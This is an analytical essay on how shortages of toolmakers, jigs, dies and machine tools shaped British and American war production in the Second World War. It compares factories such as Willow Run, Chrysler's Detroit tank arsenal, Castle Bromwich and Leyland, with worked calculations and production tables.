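North American Aviation's California plant, which built the B-25 bomber and the P-51 fighter, found that tooling shortages usually became critical in the last 30 to 60 days before it completed the first aircraft of a new project. Sohler, in *Operating Control Techniques* (1946), traced this to the company's scheduling, which gave each tool a due date just early enough for the part that needed it. This put most of the toolmaking near the end, when there were not enough toolmakers to do it.

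Suppose a new aircraft needs 80,000 hours of toolmaking in 20 weeks and the tool shops can spare 5,000 hours a week, or 100,000 in total. The shops can still finish late if they start each tool as late as its due date allows. The work may then come to 1,000 hours a week for the first ten weeks and 7,000 a week for the last ten. In that case, the shops leave 40,000 hours unused in the first half, fall 20,000 hours short in the second and finish four weeks late.

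North American could not solve this by hiring, because toolmakers were very scarce, or by working longer, because the tool departments were already working 50 to 60 hours a week. It therefore planned each project's weekly toolmaking hours, starting as early as it could, and compared the plan with the hours actually spent. In the example, 4,000 hours a week from the start would finish the tools on time.

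The shops could start early only if the engineering department had released enough drawings. If, for example, it had released only enough for 25,000 hours of work in the first ten weeks, the remaining 55,000 hours would exceed what the shops could do in the second half, and the aircraft would be a week late however well they planned. North American checked for this in advance, and if the drawings would come too late, it postponed the aircraft or reduced the amount of permanent tooling it planned for the first one.

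The company kept each tool's true due date rather than giving some tools earlier ones. Toolmakers would stop trusting the schedule if managers scolded them for missing a date on a tool that nobody needed for another six weeks. The engineers might also fail to release the drawings for the rescheduled tools in time. In the early weeks, the shops worked on whatever drawings they had.

Sohler doesn't say how many days this saved, and he was describing his own company's methods. But his explanation of the shortage is convincing because it follows from the arithmetic of the schedule. It also means companies could avoid much of the last-minute shortage without training more toolmakers.

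North American needed toolmakers again in early 1944, when the army wanted more P-51s and the company planned to raise output from 10 a day to 20. A large section of an aircraft occupies its assembly jig for hours, so a higher rate requires duplicate jigs. If a section takes eight hours and the jig is used 16 hours a day, each jig produces two sections a day, so the plant needs five jigs to build 10 aircraft a day and ten to build 20.

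That calculation assumes that workers get no faster. If practice cuts the time from 8 hours to 6.4, each jig produces 2.5 sections a day and the plant needs only eight jigs. When North American's planners allowed for this kind of improvement, they found that a surprisingly large number of the duplicates were unnecessary. A planner who ignored it would have had scarce toolmakers build jigs that soon stood idle.

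### Durable tools or quick ones

A manufacturer could often choose between a hard steel die that took weeks to make and a softer one that took days. The softer die wore out sooner and usually left more work to finish by hand.

Zinc alloy was a common material for softer dies. It melts at a fairly low temperature, so a foundry could cast a die close to its final shape from a plaster or wooden pattern, then melt it down when the part changed. British firms also used wood, cast iron and concrete.

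The break-even point depends on how many parts the tool will make. If a steel die takes F<sub>s</sub> hours to make and a zinc one F<sub>z</sub>, and each part then takes v<sub>s</sub> or v<sub>z</sub> hours of work, the steel die pays for itself after

n = (F<sub>s</sub> − F<sub>z</sub>) / (v<sub>z</sub> − v<sub>s</sub>)

parts. In this illustrative case the steel die takes 240 hours and the zinc die 40, while each part takes 0.05 hours from the steel die and 0.25 from the zinc one, mostly because of hand finishing. The break-even point is 200 / 0.2, or 1,000 parts.

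| Parts made | Total hours, zinc die | Total hours, steel die |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 290 | 290 |
| 3,000 | 790 | 390 |

This calculation treats a toolmaker's hour and a new worker's hour as equal, which they were not in 1942. Mensforth describes how firms had to weigh the unskilled labour that better tooling would save against the tool-room labour it would require. If a toolmaker's hour is worth three of a new worker's, the steel die breaks even only at 3,000 parts.

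Design changes also favour the zinc die. If the part changes after every 500 pieces, making a new die and the 500 pieces takes 265 hours with steel and 165 with zinc. Steel still takes longer even if the factory makes 10,000 pieces in all, because the comparison depends on the number made between changes.

Some new equipment reduced the need for dies. In a rubber press, a worker laid flat sheet over a shaped block, often of compressed wood, and a thick rubber pad came down and pressed the metal around it. The block replaced a matched pair of dies, so nobody had to line up two halves. A well-supplied press could make more than 20,000 parts a week. British aircraft contractors received 56 of these presses during the war, ranging from 500 to 10,000 tons. The presses were expensive, but each could be used for many designs, because a change of design made only the blocks useless.

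Routers did the same for cutting sheet to shape. The cutter, turning at about 24,000 revolutions a minute, followed a plywood, fibre or mild-steel template and cut several sheets at once. For longer runs, factories could use simplified cutting dies. One type, adapted from the printing trade, was a flexible steel strip bent to the part's outline and set in hardwood. Some simplified dies used standard ready-machined pieces, so assembling them did not require a skilled toolmaker.

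The rubber press was one of the cheaper methods, but it could not form an outward-curving flange accurately without some correction by hand. Mensforth thought metal dies were better for such parts if the quantity justified them. Ford used steel dies at Willow Run in Michigan, where it built B-24 bombers, and according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* these proved more precise and longer-lasting. The Henry Ford is a museum founded by Henry Ford, so it is not an independent source, but the claim is reasonable, though steel dies help only with parts whose design stays the same for long enough.

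A manufacturer could also build temporary tooling for the first aircraft and replace it with permanent tooling later. North American regarded this as very expensive because toolmakers had to tool the same part twice. It could still be the right choice if a few early aircraft were worth more than the toolmakers' extra time. Mensforth says that for much of the work still partly done by hand, it was virtually impossible to start a new type with all the tooling the firm wanted.

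### How a design change travelled back through the tooling

Suppose the air force wants a larger gun in a wing. The designer moves a rib and makes it deeper to clear the gun. Draughtsmen must then change the full-size drawing and its templates, and toolmakers must change the router template, the forming block and the drill jig for that rib. Because the rib has moved, fitters must also move the stops that hold it in the assembly jig and check the alignment again. The gauges change, and the tools for the neighbouring skin may have to change too. The factory must keep the old tools if squadrons still need spares for the earlier version.

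A new gun may therefore need only a few new parts but require rework at nearly every step in the table above. If the change comes before the tools are finished, the toolmakers lose less work, but the first aircraft may be delayed. Mensforth says that British forces' needs often changed before the tooling was complete.

Aircraft designs changed often. A British heavy bomber in large-scale production averaged 9.8 important modifications a month in 1942, and a fighter averaged the same in 1943. Minor changes and corrections to drawings could reach several hundred a week early in a type's production, and 15,000 or 20,000 in total.

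American aircraft makers asked the government to freeze designs so they could use mass-production methods. *The Production Record*, a later chapter of the official Army Air Forces history, recounts that the Air Corps seriously considered building its programme around a few proven models. This proved impossible because aircraft had to fight in too many climates and against too many kinds of opposition.

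British factories generally put design changes into aircraft on the production line and accepted some disruption. American factories more often kept making the old version until they could introduce the change at the first operations, and sent the aircraft built in the meantime to separate modification centres. The first centre opened at Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942, and there were twelve by July. At their peak the centres employed more than 45,000 people.

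The American method let a factory keep using its tooling while toolmakers prepared the replacements. It required extra labour to modify finished aircraft, from a dozen to many hundreds of hours each. This was tolerable for a B-17, which took 18,600 hours to build at Seattle in January 1944. The official history concludes that before 1944 the air force could not have cut this work substantially without unacceptable delays in production. Mensforth points out that published American labour figures normally omitted modification work, which makes the factories look somewhat more efficient than they were.

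### Simpler jobs needed more jigs

Before the war, American aircraft workers assembled a plane from the floor up and adjusted the parts as they went. A skilled man could make four different brackets from drawings without jigs, but a new worker needed a jig for each one.

Splitting one complicated job among several people also increased the number of fixtures needed. A gun part that a skilled machinist made in two settings might need eight fixtures if the factory divided the work into eight simple operations. Hornby reports that the makers of the Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun divided the work this way so that semi-skilled and unskilled people could do it. The programme needed 1,000 jigs and fixtures, plus others whenever the design changed. B.S.A. Guns designed them and sent drawings to the other manufacturers so that they did not have to repeat the design work.

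The saving in labour could be large. Bending an angle-section frame for a fuselage took seven hours by hand but only 20 minutes with special stretching equipment. Scientific American's *A Miracle of Production* (1944) describes an American engine builder that used many special-purpose tools to raise its output while its supply of skilled labour shrank. As at the Merlin factory, skilled work moved to the tool room, where toolmakers had to finish it before production could start.

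### The shortage of toolmakers

Both countries therefore ran short of toolmakers while training large numbers of new production workers. In Britain the makers of carriages for the 2-pounder gun insisted on interchangeable parts, which required very complete sets of jigs. Hornby says this put a heavy load on their tool rooms when demand for skilled toolmakers already exceeded supply. The firms responded by making jigs for one another.

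British manufacturers of the 6-pounder anti-tank gun also pooled their tool rooms in 1941 and standardised their jig designs, partly so that bombing one factory would not stop the rest. In groups of tank makers, one source usually supplied the jigs for every member. Pooling could not increase the number of toolmakers, but it kept several firms from designing the same fixture and gave work to tool rooms with spare capacity.

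Specialist firms expanded as well. In 1935 British makers of small tools, the official category that covers cutting tools, dies, jigs, fixtures, gauges and measuring instruments, employed about 10,000 people. By 1943 they employed about 54,000, more than 19,000 of them women. Hornby reckons that making small tools, including in the tool rooms of other companies, took at least as much labour as making machine tools. At the peak, more than 200 specialist firms made jigs and fixtures, many of them very small.

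The shortage of cutting tools, which became serious in mid-1940, was partly a distribution problem. Firms had been placing duplicate orders, and in 1941 many were building up six months' supply. Regional committees investigated that year and found that special tools were scarce, but that the only standard cutting tool in real shortage was one kind of thread-cutting tap. They arranged for firms with a surplus to pass tools to others nearby.

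### What the tooling cost

The Ministry of Aircraft Production spent more each year on tooling from firms that did not make aircraft or components. Mensforth gives these approximate figures.

| Year | Jigs, £ million | Gauges and similar, £ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2.02 | 0.63 |
| 1940 | 3.70 | 1.05 |
| 1941 | 5.22 | 1.47 |
| 1942 | 8.24 | 2.20 |
| 1943 | 8.84 | 2.31 |
| Total | 28.02 | 7.66 |

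Hornby puts the cost of aircraft jigs and fixtures made by outside firms at nearly £29 million over the same years, and says that aircraft firms probably made about half of all their jigs in their own tool rooms. The full cost was therefore somewhere near £57 million. Mensforth's estimate, which includes gauges, comes to about £71 million, or some £700 per aircraft. The £71 million is roughly half of what the government committed to plant for engines, airframes and propellers, although the plant figures cover a longer period.

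Jigs and fixtures made up nearly half the cost of tooling an airframe, according to Hornby. Mensforth gives similar figures. On one fighter, assembly jigs accounted for 25 per cent of the tooling cost, machining fixtures for 16 per cent and press tools for only 11 per cent. On one bomber, assembly jigs of all sizes accounted for 46 per cent.

A higher planned rate of output justified more tooling. British firms spent between 15 and 40 shillings on tooling for every pound of airframe weight they planned to produce per month at the peak. For 100 aircraft a month weighing 10,000 pounds each, this works out at £750,000 to £2 million.

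The closest American comparison is a bomber that had more than 13,000 press tools. That is about as many as the 10,000 to 20,000 tools of every kind that a British airframe would have had at two per part. American factories were planning for longer runs, so they could justify dies for parts that a British firm would have formed over a wooden block. But the American count covers only one type of aircraft, and its maker may have used more press tools than most.

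### Gauges

A gauge has to be much more accurate than the part it checks, so making one takes precise machines as well as skill. Britain had suffered a crisis in the supply of gauges during the First World War. To avoid another, the War Office approved a factory for ammunition gauges in 1937, and two more followed in 1939 and soon after the war began. The National Physical Laboratory, the government's measurement institute, inspected and stored the gauges. Hornby says these measures prevented any serious shortage of ammunition gauges.

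Gauges for aircraft were harder to plan because manufacturing methods changed so quickly. Aircraft manufacturers probably made more than half of their own, and engine makers an even larger share. The Machine Tool Control arranged more than £1 million of expansion at gauge makers, but the precision machine tools for many of the schemes took a long time to arrive. The Control also had firms make standard blanks in advance, so that only the final shaping remained once the size of the part was known.

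## From contract to volume output in five programmes

Chrysler began regular shipments of tanks from a new factory near Detroit about 13 months after it agreed to build them. Ford took 21 months to fly its first bomber from Willow Run, in Michigan, and up to 19 more to reach the planned production rate. The Spitfire factory at Castle Bromwich, near Birmingham, took about two years to deliver its first few aircraft.

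The table compares these three with Packard, an American car maker that built Rolls-Royce Merlin engines under licence, and Leyland Motors, a British lorry maker that built Covenanter tanks. The figures in brackets are months since the decision. Empty cells are milestones without a firm date.

| Milestone | Willow Run, B-24 bomber | Packard, Merlin engine | Detroit arsenal, M3 tank | Castle Bromwich, Spitfire | Leyland, Covenanter tank |
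|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | December 1940 (0) | June 1940 (0) | About June 1940 (0) | 1938 (0) | |
| Contract | | | August 1940 (2) | | |
| Drawings ready | | | | | |
| Building usable | | | Late January 1941 (7) | | |
| Machine tools delivered | | | From late January 1941 (7), never complete | | |
| Tooling complete | | | | After May 1940 (about 24 or more) | |
| First unit | September 1942 (21) | | April 1941 (10) | April–June 1940 (about 24) | By December 1940 |
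| Planned monthly rate reached | By April 1944 (40) | | | After December 1940 (about 30 or more) | |

None of the five programmes has a date for finished drawings, and the aircraft and tanks may never have had one, because their designs kept changing. The monthly production rate is a better guide than the date of the first unit, since a factory can build one tank or aircraft largely by hand, or from borrowed parts, long before its tooling is ready.

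Famous factories are also a biased sample, because the failures are mostly forgotten. Higgins Aircraft's plant in New Orleans cost more than $23 million and built only two transport aircraft before the war ended, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Willow Run, the Detroit arsenal and Castle Bromwich were also all new plants, whereas American aircraft production through the first year of the war came mainly from older plants that had been enlarged.

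Expanding an existing factory could be much faster. In November 1939 the Air Ministry asked Vickers-Armstrong to raise Spitfire output at Southampton from 50 a month to 100. The works averaged 121 a month in the third quarter of 1940, according to Ritchie's *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41*. Emergency measures such as longer hours and fewer spare parts helped, but the firm already had a workforce, suppliers and working tools.

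No two of the five programmes differed only in their supply of machine tools, so comparing them can't show how many months of delay a shortage of tools caused by itself.

### Detroit: designing the tank while building the factory

William Knudsen asked Chrysler to make tanks less than a week after he joined the National Defense Advisory Commission, the body that first organised American war production. Chrysler's president, K. T. Keller, supposedly agreed and then asked where he could see one. According to *Enough and On Time* (Bos and Talbot, 2001), Chrysler's engineers collected the blueprints of the army's newest tank, the M2A1, from the Rock Island arsenal in Illinois. The engineers built a full-size wooden model of the tank in four and a half weeks.

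Under the contract of 15 August 1940, the government paid $21 million to build and equip the factory. Chrysler ran it and charged $33,500 a tank, so the factory cost about as much as 630 tanks. It needed over 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 jigs and fixtures, roughly eight per machine.

The army then decided that the M2A1 was obsolete. Chrysler and the army's Ordnance Department developed a pilot model of a larger tank, the M3, while builders put up the factory. The builders started preparing the ground in September and began the steel frame two months later. Workers began moving in heavy machinery in late January 1941, before the last wall was up. A steam locomotive heated the building until its power plant was ready.

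This overlap saved months, because Chrysler could hardly have broken ground before the spring of 1941 if it had waited for a finished M3. Starting early risked wasting machines and fixtures chosen for the wrong tank, but most of the building and many standard machines would have suited any tank of about the M3's size.

The pilot M3 moved under its own power on 11 April 1941, and Chrysler showed off two tanks at a ceremony on 24 April. The factory had only 230 hourly workers at the time. It was not yet in production in any useful sense, because Chrysler's own list of shipments begins in July, with 7 tanks. Shipments then rose to 50 in August, 91 in September, 152 in October, 192 in November and 237 in December. (The list gives 19 for November, but only 192 fits its total of 729 for the year.)

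Chrysler never quite reached the last milestone at Detroit, a full set of machine tools. Keller recalled after the war that the company "never once had all of the machine tools and equipment" that its schedules called for. Output rose anyway, partly because more than 700 suppliers came to provide parts and did much of the machining in their own factories. The schedules also kept rising. Soon after Pearl Harbor there was talk of 1,000 tanks a month, but the factory's best month of the war was December 1942, when it shipped 896.

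In July 1942 Chrysler replaced the M3 with the M4 Sherman. Shipments fell from 450 tanks in June to 405 in July and 200 in August, about 300 fewer over the two months than at the June rate, then recovered to 492 in September. Bos and Talbot write that Chrysler retooled without interrupting production, and Donald Nelson of the War Production Board called the changeover the most amazing production job he had seen. The drop in shipments may partly reflect finished tanks waiting for parts, but the changeover probably also reduced production.

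Two months was still quick, partly because the two tanks were similar. The specifications in *British Tank Production, 1934-1945* (Coombs, 2011) list the same gun calibre, maximum armour thickness and track width for versions of both tanks. The Sherman weighed 31.5 tons and the M3 29 tons. Chrysler could presumably adapt many of its fixtures instead of replacing them.

### Leyland: five tanks in less than five years

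Leyland changed tank models more often. It delivered 2,682 tanks across five programmes between December 1940 and May 1945, an average of about 540 each. The first was probably the Covenanter, of which Leyland made 251, fewer than Detroit shipped in January 1942.

Leyland also made 654 Churchills, and little of its Covenanter tooling can have been useful for them. The Churchill weighed 39 tons to the Covenanter's 18, had armour up to 102 mm thick instead of 40 mm, and used a Bedford engine instead of a Meadows. The hull, armour, tracks and engine mountings all differed, so Leyland had to retool for most of the tank.

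Britain also divided tank production among many firms. In April 1941 its latest programmes had 27 assembly firms, and 89 main contractors made components for the Covenanter and four other types. Each extra assembly firm needed its own assembly fixtures, and no single factory built enough tanks of one type to justify tooling like Chrysler's. The number of suppliers was not a handicap in itself, since the Detroit arsenal had far more. Dividing production also meant that a bomb on one works could not stop the whole programme.

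Historians disagree about how far the authorities were to blame for the state of British tanks. Peter Beale, a veteran of the war, wrote a history highly critical of the government and the military authorities. Coombs thinks Beale's account lacks objectivity. He regards the early design problems as unavoidable because aircraft had priority for resources and the army needed large numbers of tanks immediately.

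The priority for aircraft held up other branches of production too in 1940, but "unavoidable" may still be too strong, because Britain could have concentrated on fewer types of tank. That would have meant choosing between designs before anyone knew which was best. The United States had an advantage because it was not yet at war in 1940 and could drop the M2A1 without leaving an army in the field short of tanks.

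### Packard and the difficulty of engines

The British offered the Merlin for production in the United States in June 1940. Knudsen tried hard to persuade Ford to build it, but Henry Ford refused an order that was partly for the British. Knudsen then turned to Packard, which accepted a large order.

Packard had the advantage of an engine that was already in production and in service. It received the British drawings and a sample engine, but is said to have found dozens of places where the two differed. American aircraft makers caused the same problem when they altered a part's tooling without correcting its drawing. A company 3,000 miles away then had to discover an alteration that the original maker's staff already knew about.

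Ford's Merlin factory in Manchester gives some idea of how long such a project took. Ford's British company began work on it in 1939 and had produced the first engines by the end of 1941. Ford did its own engineering there too, but it could consult Rolls-Royce in the same country.

Chrysler's engine plant in Chicago is an even better comparison, because Chrysler had also built the tank arsenal. The government decided on the Chicago plant after Pearl Harbor. About two years later, in January 1944, the plant shipped its first 15 engines for the B-29 bomber. Output then rose every month, to 1,229 in December. The plant eventually cost $173 million, including tools and equipment, more than eight times as much as the original tank arsenal.

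Chrysler took almost twice as long to ship aero-engines as tanks. The engines needed far more precise machining, and the company had to work more than 6,000 design changes into them during the war. It was also ordering machine tools in 1942, when their builders had more orders than they could fill. These causes are impossible to separate, but poor management is an unlikely explanation because the same firm had done so well with tanks.

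Production of even a proven engine with an experienced American maker could not be expanded quickly. Merlins were in short supply in 1944, so the Army Air Forces paid for two more plants, a $40 million one for Continental at Muskegon and a much smaller one for Packard at Toledo. Officials accepted that neither would reach full production until sometime in 1945.

### Willow Run: a changing bomber or the wrong methods?

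In December 1940 planners found that they needed more bomber factories than they had intended, and the Air Corps formed a group of manufacturers to build the B-24. Ford's original task at Willow Run was to make 100 sets of parts a month for Consolidated and Douglas to assemble at new plants in Fort Worth and Tulsa.

Ford broke ground at Willow Run in April 1941, according to Mac's Motor City Garage's *Video Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant*. In May President Roosevelt accepted a programme of 500 four-engined bombers a month, and planners enlarged Willow Run by about 200 per cent to make 150 sets of parts and 200 complete aircraft a month. According to the official history, it was fortunate for construction, if not for production, that so many new plants were unfinished and could still be enlarged.

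Ford's engineers divided the bomber into 11 major assemblies and then 69 smaller ones. They installed 136 conveyors, driven by 75 power units. Assembly Magazine reports that the hardest fixture to develop joined the fuselage to the 55-foot centre section of the wing. It also credits Ford with cutting wing assembly from 13 days to one hour. The hour is probably the interval between finished wings, since it matches the factory's eventual rate of about one bomber an hour. If so, the comparison exaggerates the saving in labour.

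The first Willow Run bomber flew in September 1942. By then critics in Detroit had nicknamed the factory "Willit Run?". In April 1944 it built 453 aircraft, more than the 350 aircraft and sets of parts a month planned in 1941.

The Henry Ford museum attributes much of the trouble to the government's constant design changes. Ford's methods relied on a fixed design, and every change meant slow, expensive alterations to the assembly line. The B-24 was still an immature aircraft. In December 1940, according to Quigley, Consolidated had completed only seven and delivered three.

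The drawings covered only about 80 per cent of the aircraft, and many contradicted one another. Ford redrew the whole bomber, turning 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000 that workers new to aircraft could follow. Consolidated's experienced staff could fill gaps in a drawing from memory, but Ford had to put that knowledge on paper before it could design the tools.

*The Production Record*, an official account, lays more of the blame on Ford. It reports that the company started production later than most other airframe makers, had many difficulties adapting car-making methods to aircraft, and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had first sought. Consolidated also had to cope with changes to the B-24, but the labour it needed for each aircraft at San Diego fell from 24,800 man-hours in January 1943 to 14,500 a year later.

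These two explanations are compatible. Ford chose hard steel dies where aircraft firms usually used soft ones, and it replaced some riveted parts with castings. Both choices work best for a long run of identical aircraft. The government made the changes, but Ford's method made each one more expensive. The fairest criticism of Ford is that it expected a fixed design in 1941, when the B-24 had barely entered service.

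Labour was another limit. The plant eventually had some 40,000 workers on a site that had been farmland, so the authorities built a village to help house them. The tank arsenal was also built on farmland, but it had only about 5,400 workers in late 1942.

Consolidated's labour hours per bomber at San Diego give a rough idea of how much labour mattered at Willow Run. In April 1944 Willow Run worked two nine-hour shifts, six days a week, or about 234 hours a month for each worker. At Consolidated's January 1944 hours per bomber, building 453 bombers in a month would have taken 28,000 workers, including those at subcontractors. At its January 1943 hours, it would have taken 48,000. Better tooling probably accounts for part of the fall in hours, but practice must account for part of it too. Ford could hardly have built 453 bombers a month in early 1943 even if every die had been ready.

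Other new bomber plants were also slow. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, General Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, told his staff that he estimated four of them, in Omaha, Kansas City, Fort Worth and Tulsa, were using no more than a fifth of their capacity in December 1942. Tulsa and Fort Worth depended on parts from Ford, so Ford may have been holding them back. But Kansas City and Omaha built other bombers, and established aircraft firms managed them. None of the American combat-aircraft plants authorised after June 1940 reached full production before 1943.

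Knudsen had apparently expected industry to need 18 months to get the tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output, according to *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*, an article from the USO, the American armed-forces charity. Willow Run took 17 months from breaking ground to its first flight and another 19 to reach its April 1944 output of 453 aircraft. Knudsen's estimate was for industry as a whole and comes from a modern account, but by that standard the factory was roughly on time. It was late mainly by comparison with Ford's reputation and boasts.

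Willow Run reached its last milestone, the planned production rate, 19 months after its first aircraft. Ford spent those months altering tools and training people, and there is no good way to divide the time between the two.

### Castle Bromwich: mismanaged or nearly ready?

In 1938 the Nuffield organisation, which made Morris cars, agreed to run a government factory meant to build 240 Spitfires a month. Two years later it had delivered almost none, and a parliamentary committee had begun to look into the matter. On 20 May 1940 Lord Beaverbrook, the new Minister of Aircraft Production, told Vickers-Armstrong, which owned the Spitfire's designer, Supermarine, to take over.

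Vickers found that the tooling was incomplete. Speeding up production meant making many machined parts by precision methods, for which the factory had neither the equipment nor the people. Vickers also ordered 24 more wing jigs because there were too few. The system for moving work through the machine department had broken down, and Vickers brought in Joseph Lucas, an equipment manufacturer, to reorganise it. The department was working efficiently by July. Vickers also lent experienced staff and replaced a production control system that workers had found ways to abuse.

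| Average Spitfires a month, 1940 | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bromwich | About 3 | 39 | 76 |
| Southampton | 77 | 121 | 59 |

(The second-quarter figure for Castle Bromwich appears in print as 33, but this is almost certainly 3.3. A rise from 33 to 39 would not be the significant increase that Ritchie describes.)

The usual explanation is that Nuffield managed the factory badly. The state of the machine department supports this, because the machines were there but work was not getting through them. Vickers and Lucas fixed this in about two months, which suggests Nuffield could have done so earlier.

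Ritchie raises another possibility, that the factory had already overcome many of its early problems when Vickers arrived. The factory delivered about ten aircraft by the end of June, within six weeks of the takeover. Nobody could have equipped an empty factory in that time, but Vickers could have brought in parts from elsewhere, as it did when it started a bomber factory at Chester.

Two years was also fairly normal for car makers new to aircraft. The first government aircraft factories under car firms, planned in 1936, began production in 1938. The programme behind Castle Bromwich was supposed to give Britain its full capacity only at the end of 1941. By that timetable, the factory was less late than it looked in May 1940, when Britain urgently needed fighters.

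The critics had their own interests too. Sir Charles Craven had been managing director of Vickers-Armstrong until he joined the Air Ministry that April, and Ritchie believes that Beaverbrook acted on Craven's advice. Vickers had good reason to describe the mess it inherited in strong terms. But it also ordered 24 wing jigs and called in another company to help, which is good evidence that the problem was real.

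Judging by the growth in output, Castle Bromwich was no longer badly run once Vickers had taken over. It built about 355 Spitfires by the end of 1940, nearly all in six months. The Vickers factory at Chester, which had experienced management from the start, built 99 Wellington bombers in its first six months and 303 in its first nine. The Wellington was a much larger aircraft, so Castle Bromwich did not necessarily do better than Chester.

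The most likely explanation is that Nuffield had assembled most of a factory but could not finish the tooling or control the flow of parts, and that Vickers could. Tooling was the last milestone before output rose. Even then, the factory was making only about a third of its planned 240 a month at the end of 1940, partly because of bombing. In August the managers estimated that the night shift was at most 50 to 60 per cent as efficient as the day shift, because people were afraid of air raids. If the shifts were the same size, that fear reduced output by at least 20 per cent compared with two normal shifts.

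Castle Bromwich started production late, but by the last quarter of 1940 it was making more Spitfires than Southampton, which German bombers had attacked in September.

### Proven designs, borrowed tooling and experienced managers

A new factory got into production fastest when it was given a design that another factory was already making, along with some of that factory's tools. Gloster began producing Hurricane fighters 12 months after receiving its orders, using jigs and tools made by Hawker and A.V. Roe. Vickers started at Chester with parts from its Weybridge works and Weybridge's subcontractors, and the first Chester Wellingtons appeared about 14 months after the Air Ministry approached the company.

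| Wellingtons built, cumulative | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weybridge, the original factory | 29 | 86 | 146 | 203 |
| Chester, the second factory | 12 | 99 | 303 | 489 |

Chester started more slowly than Weybridge had, then overtook it within six months. Weybridge had already found many of the faults in the drawings and tools. Chester was also a purpose-built assembly plant with a large network of suppliers, so the design does not explain all of the difference.

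A.V. Roe saved time in a similar way with the Lancaster bomber, which could use many of the jigs and tools already on order for its unsuccessful predecessor, the Manchester. Reusing them saved the government £1.7 million. A.V. Roe received a production order in November 1940 and delivered the first Lancaster in October 1941. Ford, by contrast, had to produce new drawings for the B-24 and make its own tools from them.

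Existing machines were useful mainly when the new product was similar to what they had made before. For some of its Shermans, Chrysler designed an engine that joined five of its car engines, so it could make much of the engine on familiar machinery. It shipped 212 of these in July 1942 and 1,057 in December. When Ford took on Pratt & Whitney aero-engines, its existing tools met only about a tenth of its needs. That result is much closer to the car makers' warnings than to Walter Reuther's claim that adapted car machinery could do 85 per cent of the work.

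A proven design might be out of date before the factory was ready. The British government chose established aircraft for the first factories run by car firms so that complete drawings would be available from the outset. One of the two aircraft, the Battle bomber, was obsolete by the time the factories began production in 1938. In Germany, the car maker Opel finished tooling for an ageing aircraft shortly before it received orders to tool up for a newer one.

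From 1938 the Air Ministry therefore took the opposite risk and planned factories for bombers that had not yet flown. The Spitfire avoided both problems because it was already in production when Castle Bromwich was being equipped, and improved versions remained useful until 1945. Nobody could have been sure in 1938 that it would remain useful for so long, when the ministry expected to replace it with a newer fighter.

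The Detroit arsenal later allowed a rough comparison of Army and Chrysler management. When the Korean War began in 1950, the Army's Ordnance Department was running the plant. TIME's *Upheaval at the Arsenal* reported that the Army, with a fully equipped factory, had built far fewer tanks in 18 months than the 729 Chrysler had built in the same time starting from bare ground. The Secretary of the Army gave the plant back to Chrysler.

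The comparison makes Chrysler look somewhat better than it should, because in 1950 the Army was again waiting for a new tank design and was refitting old Shermans in the meantime. But a lack of machine tools is unlikely to explain the Army's poor result, since the factory already had them. Chrysler went on to build 3,443 of the new M47 tanks there within two years.

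## How far tools held output back, and when other shortages took over

A shortage of machine tools was probably the most widespread physical limit on American and British war production from late 1940 until early 1942. During 1942 other shortages became just as limiting, and by mid-1943 the United States had more machine tools than it was using.

| Period | Main limits in the United States | Main limits in Britain |
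|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Contract terms in the summer, then machine tools | Machine tools for army supply; bombing and dispersal in aircraft production |
| 1941 | Machine tools, above all for engines, and increasingly metals | Machine tools in many aircraft schemes; the after-effects of dispersal |
| 1942 | Tooling, components, materials and inexperience in new plants | Specialised machines, components and labour |
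| 1943 | Labour, management and changes of design | Labour, and a few types of machine that saved it |

### How to tell whether a factory was waiting for tools

A shortage of machine tools is limiting a factory's output if the building is finished, the workers are trained, the metal is in stock, and output rises soon after the missing machines arrive. A large backlog of machine orders is weaker evidence, because the factory may have ordered machines it could not yet use.

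Machine tools can determine when a factory starts production and still account for only part of its delay. Suppose the building is ready in month 10, the materials in month 11, the workforce in month 12 and the machines in month 15, when production starts. If the machines came one month sooner, production would start one month sooner, but if they came five months sooner, it would start only three months sooner, because the workers would not be ready until month 12.

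Few wartime records give all four dates for one factory. British torpedo production comes closest to passing the whole test, since output followed the planned deliveries of machines almost exactly. Elsewhere the evidence is less direct. Idle machines don't prove that a factory had enough tools, because it may run its few gear grinders day and night while its lathes stand idle after five o'clock.

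### 1940: contracts in America, bombing in Britain

American aircraft makers spent the summer of 1940 disputing contract terms with the government. On 28 June Congress lowered the limit on their profits from government contracts from 12 per cent of cost to 8 per cent, and the manufacturers refused to sign contracts. They said they could not estimate costs while wages and material prices were likely to rise and the aircraft were new to them. They also wanted the faster tax write-off for new plant, which Congress was still debating.

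The Air Corps had been ready to negotiate since 15 June, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. In August, seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 aircraft, the War Department had signed contracts for 33. Including other programmes, it had ordered 343 combat aircraft in the 100 days to 20 August, a rate of about 1,250 a year, when the president was asking for 50,000 aircraft of all kinds. Early in October, Congress replaced the profit limit with an excess-profits tax and allowed the faster write-off.

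The dispute therefore delayed contracts by nearly four months. It probably delayed tool orders by only about two months, since from 15 August manufacturers could buy tools and equipment before signing. The loss of output was smaller still, because the British kept ordering throughout. They ordered 6,000 more aircraft in August and September, and some manufacturers had so much British work that even in October they were not eager for American contracts. But a firm that ordered its machines in August instead of June also joined a longer queue at the tool builders.

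The plants also had spare hours, as most American aircraft factories were running little more than one shift when the war in Europe began. The Air Corps thought they could make 15,000 military aircraft a year, though they had built fewer than 4,000 aircraft of all kinds in 1938. According to the official history, that estimate was too optimistic because military aircraft were usually much heavier than civilian ones. But in early June 1940 General Brett of the Air Corps still believed that airframe companies should use their existing plants fully before expanding. He was more worried about engines, which took far more machine tools to make.

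In Britain the departments that ran war production were well short of the machines they wanted. Hornby gives these figures, several of them estimates.

| Period | Aircraft production: wanted | Received | Army supply: wanted | Received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 1939–Dec 1940 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 45,000 | 30,000 |
| 1941 | 38,611 | 32,000 | 26,000 | 29,000 |
| 1942 | 32,928 | 30,631 | 26,000 | 31,000 |
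| 1943 | 24,650 | 21,498 | 11,000 | 13,000 |

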